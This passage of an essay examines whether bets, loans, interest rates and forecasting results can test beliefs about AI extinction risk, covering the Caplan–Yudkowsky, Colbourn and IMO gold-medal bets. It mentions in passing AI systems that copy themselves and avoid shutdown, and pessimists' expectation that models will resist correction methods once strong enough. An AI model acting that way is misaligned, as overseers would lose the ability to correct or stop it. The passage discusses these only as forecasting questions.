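- bet: k · d · (1 − p)

Both costs contain d·(1 − p), so it cancels when she compares them. Whatever she thinks about AI, the bet is the better deal if k is less than (1 + i)^T. At 3% above inflation, she would owe a bank $147 after thirteen years on a $100 loan, while Caplan wants $200. Someone who is certain of doom and someone who is certain of safety should therefore both go to the bank if they need $100, though their credences may affect how much they want to borrow.

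Caplan seems to agree about his side of the bet. He described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since otherwise he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has also long known about the problem. Years before the bet, he proposed a market in bets like this, and Robin Hanson, whom he later debated about AI, answered that its prices would only reveal interest rates. In *Betting on bad futures*, a short discussion of Jones's idea, a commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky himself says he should have just said "Oops" in that exchange.

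The same objection came up over the bet between Grilo and Colbourn. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the comments that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about €15,000 four years later. He saw four-year personal loans as the relevant market for the bet. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular, although he owned a house and other investments. He could only get loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, and he worried that the rate might go above 15%.

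But even at 15% a year, a €10,000 loan would grow to only about €16,700 over the length of the bet, while Colbourn promised Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. A loan secured on cryptocurrency is also risky in other ways, because the lender can sell the collateral if its price falls far enough. Still, the difference suggests that Colbourn wanted something from the bet besides the money.

A bet avoids this problem if its repayment depends on more than survival. A commenter on Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. A bank loan is different because it must be repaid even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If we ignore interest, the bet is good for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance that he will have to pay is below 1%. If he thinks there's a 50%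 chance that someone will build an unaligned superintelligence, he has to be more than 98% sure that it would destroy the world.

This bet comes much closer to testing the claim in his book's title than the 2017 bet does. Unfortunately, $10 is a trivial sum, and the two sides might never agree on whether an AI counts as unaligned. The commenter was quite certain that every future AI would be unaligned.

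### Default and locked-up money

The optimist in these bets pays years before he can be repaid, and the person who owes him may expect to be dead by then. Someone who sincerely believes in doom has a good reason to spend everything before the debt is due. As one participant in the 2012 discussion put it, believing that the world will end next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan.

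Optimists can ask for a larger repayment to cover this risk, and the terms of the bet then partly reflect how much they trust the pessimist to repay. At Jones's suggested prices, with a discount rate of 3% over twelve years, the pessimist needs a p above 29% for the secured bet at $2 to be worthwhile, and above 64% for the unsecured bet at $4. That difference can come entirely from the pessimist's lack of collateral, without either person changing their mind about the end of the world.

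Collateral protects the optimist but can leave the pessimist worse off than if she hadn't bet. Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn, according to a participant in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Suppose a pessimist has €20,000 in savings and wants PauseAI to have €10,000. She could promise the €20,000 to an optimist, lock it away until the deadline, and have the optimist give PauseAI €10,000 now. If the world ends, she never gets to use the locked-up money. If it doesn't, she loses all of it except any interest. Without betting, she could give PauseAI €10,000 herself and keep the other €10,000 to use as she likes.

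Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half his money anyway, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. He can back the bet with that money at little sacrifice. But someone who is 99% sure of doom within five years has much less reason to save for afterwards, so locking up money is a real sacrifice. Secured bets therefore work better for moderate pessimists than for the nearly certain, whose sincerity people most want to test.

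A house is better collateral, because its owner can keep living in it. Colbourn was willing to put up his, and offered to bet up to $250,000. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract, and he relied mostly on his reputation instead.

Such deals are hard to enforce, so bruce (2025) published *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, which treats each payment as a gift. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. Bruce said these odds were less favourable than Grilo's, and Colbourn repays only one and a half times the money in total. But part of the repayment is due much sooner, so the interest rate is about 21% a year, the same as Grilo's.

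Researchers can avoid both default and collateral by giving the money away, since participants then owe nothing. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, studied members of a religious group who expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. They offered members a choice between prizes payable before and after that date, and varied the amounts. Someone who would rather have $5 before the date than $500 shortly after it acts as though the later payment has less than a 1% chance of being useful to her. Her discount rate hardly matters because the payments are only a few weeks apart.

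A similar test for AI would offer experts a choice between $100 now and a much larger sum in 2030 from someone they trust to pay. It would work less well, because with a wait of several years the discount rate would again affect the choice, and because an expert with access to cheap loans could choose the later payment and borrow against it now. It would also measure only sincerity, and the group's sincere belief about May 21, 2011 turned out to be false.

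### Reasons to bet besides winning

Colbourn said his major motive was signalling. He wanted to show how serious he was and challenge people who dismiss the risk to be equally serious, which a bank loan wouldn't have done. He would have preferred to bet against someone hostile to his concerns, and he thought a smaller sum would have attracted less attention. One participant complained that it's slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when you expect to lose money and make up for it in publicity.

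Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. Besides the 50% chance of never having to repay, he thought his investments would on average more than double before the deadline. That makes his acceptance even weaker evidence about his p. If he expects his money to double in four years, after inflation, the promise costs him no more than €10,000 in today's terms, and he should take the bet even with a p of zero. He also thought that $10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027, which gives him nearly as strong a reason to accept, whatever his p.

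Yudkowsky had a stranger motive in 2017, when he asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world. He wanted Caplan's amazing luck to save it. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each the year before, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "bet-winning abilities".

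In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky emphasised that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. But he added that people might draw conclusions from his choice of date, because when he jokingly imagined what to ask for, survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably request. This hints that he was worried about the 2020s, but nobody can turn it into a probability. People treat a joke as a forecast when they cite the bet as proof that he expected extinction by 2030, or plan to hold it against him on January 1 of that year.

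The size of the stake also matters. Yudkowsky can lose at most $200 over thirteen years, and the bet brings his cause a good deal of attention. Another of Caplan's commenters remarked that betting a trivial amount relative to one's income is a poor way to signal sincerity about the most important question in the world. Colbourn's €20,000 stake is a stronger signal of sincerity.

### Should the pessimists be deep in debt?

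If a loan is as good as a bet, a pessimist with a credit card can bet on doom at any time. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would. This is his best argument, because it doesn't require the pessimist to find someone to bet with. A commenter on Jones's post had made a similar point about survivalists. They could take out a very large mortgage on remote land, pay only the interest, and keep the land when society collapses, yet they don't seem to be heavily in debt.

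Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies to the argument in *AI*, a post he published as thezvi with practical advice for people worried about AI. He thinks superhuman AI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it soon, but he advises against taking on much debt apart from a mortgage. He asks what someone who borrows money until 2033 plans to do if the world still exists then. If she plans to repay, she has to start preparing now and so gains little from the loan; otherwise, she is planning to cheat the lender.

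He also thinks extra spending soon stops being worth much. Living as if there's no tomorrow might be fun for a month, but not for years, and she would worry the whole time about being ruined if the world survives. Pessimists are also often much surer of what will happen than of when. Mowshowitz says Yudkowsky believes that AGI could come very soon, is all but inevitable by 2050, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who believes this still has a large chance of being alive when a ten-year loan comes due.

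How much borrowing should we expect, then? Suppose a woman earns the same amount in each of the next two decades and can borrow or save at 5% a year above inflation. She values every doubling of her spending equally, so that going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 helps her as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. She cares only about her own spending, doesn't prefer sooner to later for its own sake, and would repay whatever she owed. If p is her credence that the world will end between the two decades, her best plan is to spend

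(1 + 1/1.05^10) / (2 − p)

times her income in the first decade.

| Her credence in doom within ten years | Her best plan for the first decade |
|---|---|
| 5% | save 17% of her income |
| 20% | save 10% |
| 50% | borrow 8% |
| 95% | borrow 54% |
| 99% | borrow 60% |

Someone who worries about AI shouldn't borrow at all unless she puts the probability of doom above about 39%. The formula is the same as for the bets, with a bank in the optimist's place. So Caplan is wrong about most people who worry about AI. Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom in the next decade should save somewhat less than her neighbours, a difference nobody would notice.

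He has a stronger case against people who are nearly certain and also expect the end soon. At 95%, the woman should borrow so much that, if the world survives, she will have to live on about an eighth of her income for the second decade. Mowshowitz partly concedes this. He says it's fair to check whether people who claim the world is definitely ending very soon act on that belief.

But the calculation leaves a lot out. Few banks would give her a ten-year loan of more than half her income with nothing to pay until the end. If she had to pay interest each year at, say, 7%, she would pay $70,000 over ten years to borrow $100,000. The example also assumes that she would rather spend money on herself than on anything else, whereas many pessimists are trying to prevent the catastrophe. Some of them want to have money later, in case a chance to help comes up. Others think money does more good now,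 so they have a reason to borrow. Colbourn is one of them, and he tried to get a loan.

Some people have also acted on such beliefs in less dramatic ways. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* reports similar behavior in its title, but its readers replied that saving still made sense for them. One pointed out that Americans can often withdraw retirement savings early, so a pessimist gives up less by saving than it seems.

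A layperson can't infer much from whether an expert saves for retirement either. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that most people who don't save just don't plan ahead, and most who do are being prudent in the ordinary way. Not saving would also make sense for someone who expects a utopia where savings are meaningless.

### Refusing a bet and offering one

Suppose a layperson offers an expert $100 now if the expert will pay back $200 in 2030, and the expert says no. The expert may have a cheaper loan available, expect the catastrophe in 2045, expect an AI that takes control without killing everyone, or not want to tie up $200. All of these reasons are compatible with believing that catastrophe is 99% likely, so the refusal is very weak evidence that the expert is exaggerating.

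An expert's refusal to bet would be stronger evidence if the layperson first ruled out other reasons for it. She would need an expert who says he is 99% sure that everyone will be dead by 2030, can't borrow elsewhere, has a use for the money now and doesn't have to put up collateral. If he refused to take the money in exchange for a promise to repay even twice as much after 2030, his behaviour would be hard to reconcile with his 99%. He might still dislike gambling or think it unseemly to profit from such a thing. And if he didn't believe his own figure, the layperson would have learned something about his honesty, but not whether the right figure is 90% or 1%.

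Her own willingness to bet shows even less. If she paid $100 at the end of 2026 to get $200 back in 2030, she would earn about 25% a year above inflation, and plenty of people want returns like that. After Grilo announced his bet, several readers asked to bet against Colbourn too, one of them for up to six figures. Some of them were worried about AI themselves. A person with a discount rate of 5% could think there was a one in three chance of extinction by the end of 2027 and still want Grilo's side of the bet, if she was sure that Colbourn would repay her as long as he was alive.

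Even a layperson who bets her house that AI won't kill anyone shows only that she is sincere, as the losing bettors in Fischhoff's quiz experiment were. Making the bet gives her no new information about AI.

Settling the bet would usually add only a little information. Suppose one person gave extinction by 2030 a 20% chance and another gave it practically none. If humanity survives, the second person will have given that outcome 1.25 times the probability that the first did. Someone who had thought their two views of AI equally credible should then give the second about a 56% chance of being right. Survival would be strong evidence only against someone who had been nearly certain of extinction by 2030, and neither Yudkowsky nor Colbourn is known to have been.

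Anyone around to look up the results of end-of-the-world bets will also find that the optimists won every one, whether the risk had been 1% or 50%. Bets like these can't break Caplan's perfect record, because nobody would be alive to record a loss. A pessimist can only win a bet that people can check if it is about something that happens while they are still alive.

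## Bets on what should happen before any catastrophe

Optimists and pessimists can also bet on events that should come before any catastrophe, such as a jump in AI's abilities or in the size of the world economy. The result matters for p(doom) only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is because of their views of AI.

### Should a theory of doom predict anything sooner?

Some critics think pessimists should be able to name plenty of earlier events to bet on. They argue that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should also be able to make confident predictions about AI before then, including some that other people wouldn't make. Similarly, an astronomer who forecasts an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid will be next Tuesday.

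Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who knew physics could have expected people to send a probe to the Moon one day without knowing when they would do it or what rockets would look like in five years.

Both arguments can be tested on a balloon that someone keeps pumping up. As with the airliner that lost its controls, everyone can be sure how it will end, with the balloon bursting, without knowing which stroke of the pump will burst it or where the tear will start. The theory that it will burst also predicts that the rubber will get thinner with every stroke before then. But anyone who thought the balloon could stretch forever would predict that too, so seeing it happen can't show who is right.

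We are sure the balloon will burst because we have seen others burst. Someone who had never seen that happen could pull a strip of the same rubber until it snapped. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a pessimist who is 99% sure needs a similar test on weaker AI, one for which her theory and its rivals predict different results. The difficulty of predicting the path to catastrophe may excuse her lack of a record of successful predictions, but it doesn't give her another reason to be so confident.

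Optimists have the same problem. One defender of the pessimists pointed out that the pessimists predicted things most people rejected, such as that AGI was possible within our lifetimes and that it would act on its own rather than wait to be used like a tool. People who denied this have lost credibility. But an optimist who expected the same things and thinks they will end well has so far made the same predictions as the pessimists, so events have not yet tested one view against the other.

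Yudkowsky also suggested a way to bet without predicting the course of AI progress himself. Christiano expected smooth progress, so he could list many specific forecasts, and Yudkowsky, who expected more surprises, would bet against the list as a whole. If Christiano was 90% sure of each of fifty forecasts and only 35 came true, he would have been too confident about the course of progress. Little came of the idea. Even if Yudkowsky had won such a bet, he could have done so without knowing anything about the eventual outcome of AI.

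### The olympiad bet

After hours of discussion in November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest gives school students six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and about 8% of contestants win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their predictions. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They bet no money, and Christiano settled on 8% and 16% as the probabilities for scoring the result.

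Forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8% at the time. Christiano's first guess had been lower, but he raised it after looking at old problems and the scores needed for gold.

An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The olympiad's own graders marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

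Neither system solved the sixth problem, and Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, so *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the result less than clear-cut. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal depended partly on luck, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was one of only three that hard since 2000. Christiano had allowed for this kind of luck, estimating in notes on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that an AI able to solve only the easier types of problem would win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

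Still, the medal came much sooner than most forecasters once expected. The median forecast for when an AI would win gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

### What the result is worth

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by 2 to 1. Christiano had agreed in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

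Suppose a layperson finds two experts equally credible, one with a p(doom) of 99% and the other with 10%, and averages the two to get her own, 54.5%. If the first expert wins a bet like this and she doubles his weight, her p(doom) rises to 69%.

That is too large a change to base on a mathematics contest. Christiano wrote that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, and that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. One reader suggested a ratio of about 1.05 to 1, and Christiano agreed that telling observers to double Yudkowsky's weight would be unreasonable. A ratio of 1.05 to 1 raises the layperson's p(doom) from 54.5% to 55.6%.

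Another commenter had given gold a 30% chance, explaining only that it was "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, the commenter beat Yudkowsky by nearly 2 to 1, but that would be a terrible reason to adopt their p(doom).

The result could matter more to someone who has already connected it to the danger. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Someone who agrees with those numbers, and thinks doom is 80% likely after a sudden takeoff and 20% likely after a gradual one, should raise her p(doom) from 38% to 50% after a gold medal. But with those views her p(doom) could never exceed 80%, even if further results made her certain of a sudden takeoff.

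### Looking for better questions

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but couldn't find any clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days". The 22 people in the study, who were chosen because they disagreed about AI, searched more systematically. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, they spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of those answers were due by 2030.

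One of the best tests was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart on the risk of catastrophe, and they expected the answer to bring them only about 1.2 points closer on average. Economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were even worse tests.

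The institute uses two imaginary participants to illustrate how much a good question could matter. One is worried and has a p(doom) of 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result, which would lower her estimate to about 6%, while any other result would raise it to about 30%. The other is a sceptic with a p(doom) of 1%. He sees a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise his estimate to about 3.4%, while any other result would lower it to about 0.4%. Even if his estimate more than tripled, it would still be far below her initial 25%.

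These questions do little to settle the disagreement, partly because the two groups disagree about dates. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Events up to 2030 can provide little evidence about whether the sceptics are right about the following four centuries.

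### Bets on economic upheaval

Karnofsky thinks AI could transform the world economy but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Caplan expects it to spread slowly, as electricity did. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of their bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums are adjusted for inflation. Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count unusual production, even things that misaligned AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes.

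Karnofsky should expect to gain if he thinks such an upheaval has more than a one in six chance. Output has to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years.

Neither result would be strong evidence about p(doom). Karnofsky wins if the economy either booms or collapses, whether or not AI is the cause, so he could win because of a nuclear war. A boom would count against the view that AI is mostly hype, but many optimists expect one too. The stakes are void if either man dies, so nobody would pay if AI killed everyone.

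An economic boom could even count against Yudkowsky and in favour of Christiano, who is less pessimistic. In the comments on the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky listed events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but had trouble writing terms that would let Yudkowsky win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

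A bet on mass unemployment has a similar weakness, because anyone who expects AI to do all the work predicts it, whether they think we will then live in a paradise or be killed by AI.

A bet on a collapse of the AI industry mostly tests whether AI is a bubble. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person staked $5,000 against another's $25,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026. At least two of these three things have to happen:

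- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- The chipmaker Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

All three companies' revenues are far above these levels, so the person who bet on a crash will almost certainly lose. But people who expect AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone have no particular reason to expect a crash.

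### Betting on a moratorium

In 2026 someone on LessWrong proposed a bet that would pay pessimists when they could use the money. The pessimist bets that governments will do something that makes survival more likely, such as the United States passing a moratorium on data centres before 2030. If the moratorium passes, she collects in a world where she expects to live longer. If it doesn't, she loses money she expected to have less time to spend. Her opponent doesn't need an opinion about AI risk, because the bet is about politics.

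Suppose she thinks the moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. She gives herself a 90% chance of living to enjoy her savings if it passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The moratorium's odds of passing are 1 to 9. When she decides what to do with money that she would otherwise save, she should multiply those odds by the ratio of her two chances of survival:

(1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1

At odds of 1 to 1, she should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. An unworried person who agreed with her about the politics would pay only 10 cents. The difference shows how much she thinks the moratorium would improve her chances of survival.

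But an observer sees only what she pays, and someone who pays 50 cents may think the moratorium is 50% likely to pass. The calculation also applies only to money she would otherwise have saved. At 10 cents a ticket, a dollar buys a 10% chance of $10, which is worth about 90 cents to her because she may die before spending it. That is better than saving the dollar, which is worth only 18 cents to her, but worse than spending it now, which is worth the full dollar. So a pessimist who sees little point in saving can reasonably refuse this bet too.

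Readers of the proposal also pointed out that, as with bets on survival, the money wouldn't matter much if AI made everyone rich. They added that a $100 bet that a moratorium will pass gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to block it.

### Interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to die soon or to become much richer have less reason to save, so they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes rates up.

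A simple version of the theory assumes, as in the earlier borrowing example, that people value every doubling of their spending equally. The real interest rate is then roughly

r = δ + g + h

Here δ is how much people prefer having things sooner, g is the growth rate of their spending, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. The table shows how much different beliefs about extinction would add to the rate if the risk were the same every year.

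| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Added to the yearly real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 10 points |
| 99% | 15 points |

Rich countries' governments pay far less than 15% above inflation to borrow for thirty years, so investors as a group are nowhere near certain of doom in that time. But a 5% risk would raise interest rates too little to distinguish from their ordinary movements. A larger rise would also be ambiguous, because expecting growth to be 2.3 percentage points faster raises rates as much as a 50% chance of extinction.

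Market prices are usually worth taking seriously because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting them. This correction works badly when the question is extinction. An investor who knew that everyone would die in 2040 could borrow cheaply and spend the money before then, but one person's spending hardly affects the interest rate. She could make a fortune only if other investors came to agree with her early enough for her to spend it. Low rates are therefore good evidence of what most investors believe about extinction, but weak evidence that they are right.

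### Short-selling

Cowen has asked why people who fear AI don't short the stock market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. Some worried people have instead made a lot of money by buying shares in Nvidia. They were right that AI would be important, but their profits aren't evidence that it will be deadly.

Shorting helps a pessimist only if prices fall while she can still use the money. Suppose she is 95% sure of doom but sees only a 15% chance that visible disasters will crash the market first. Otherwise, she expects AI companies to make enormous profits until the end. Even though she is nearly certain of doom, she would be foolish to short their shares.

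Insuring against a crash is also expensive if she doesn't know when it will come. One fund that gains when markets become more volatile lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, so someone who bought it too early could lose nearly all of their investment before the crash.

Cowen's challenge is stronger against pessimists who expect the public to become frightened well before the catastrophe. If frightened investors would sell their shares, those pessimists should expect prices to fall, and could profit by betting on the fall beforehand. If they don't try, it's fair to ask whether they think investors will stay calm until it's too late, or think nobody can predict when the panic will start.

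### How many results it would take

Raising p(doom) from 10% to 99% multiplies the odds of doom by 891. The table shows how many independent results that increase would take if they all favoured doom by the same ratio.

| How strongly each result favours doom | Results needed to go from 10% to 95% | Results needed to go from 10% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1 | 106 | 140 |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 10 |
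| 9 to 1 | 3 | 4 |

It would take the same number of equally strong results in the other direction to bring someone from 99% down to 10%.

A result can favour one group of forecasters by 9 to 1 and still be weaker evidence than that for an AI catastrophe. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. AI specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so if he does say so, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1. But the specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at only 3%, so their success would be a reason to prefer that estimate to the superforecasters' 0.38%, not a reason to believe an estimate of 95%.

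Ten results about AI's abilities might also count as only one or two independent pieces of evidence, like the tournament's four results on AI. Once both sides agree that AI will become extremely capable, further progress is not evidence for either side's view.

Bets about what AI systems try to do would be more useful. Suppose researchers have a method that makes today's models accept correction, and a pessimist gives it a 10% chance of working on the next generation while an optimist gives it 90%. A layperson who is 99% sure of catastrophe could take the pessimist's figure as the chance of success if catastrophe is coming, and the optimist's as the chance if it isn't. If the method then worked, her estimate should drop to about 92%, and after four independent successes like that, it should be below 2%. But many pessimists expect such methods to keep working until AI is strong enough to resist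 them. They would also give the method 90%, so its success would give her no reason to change her mind.
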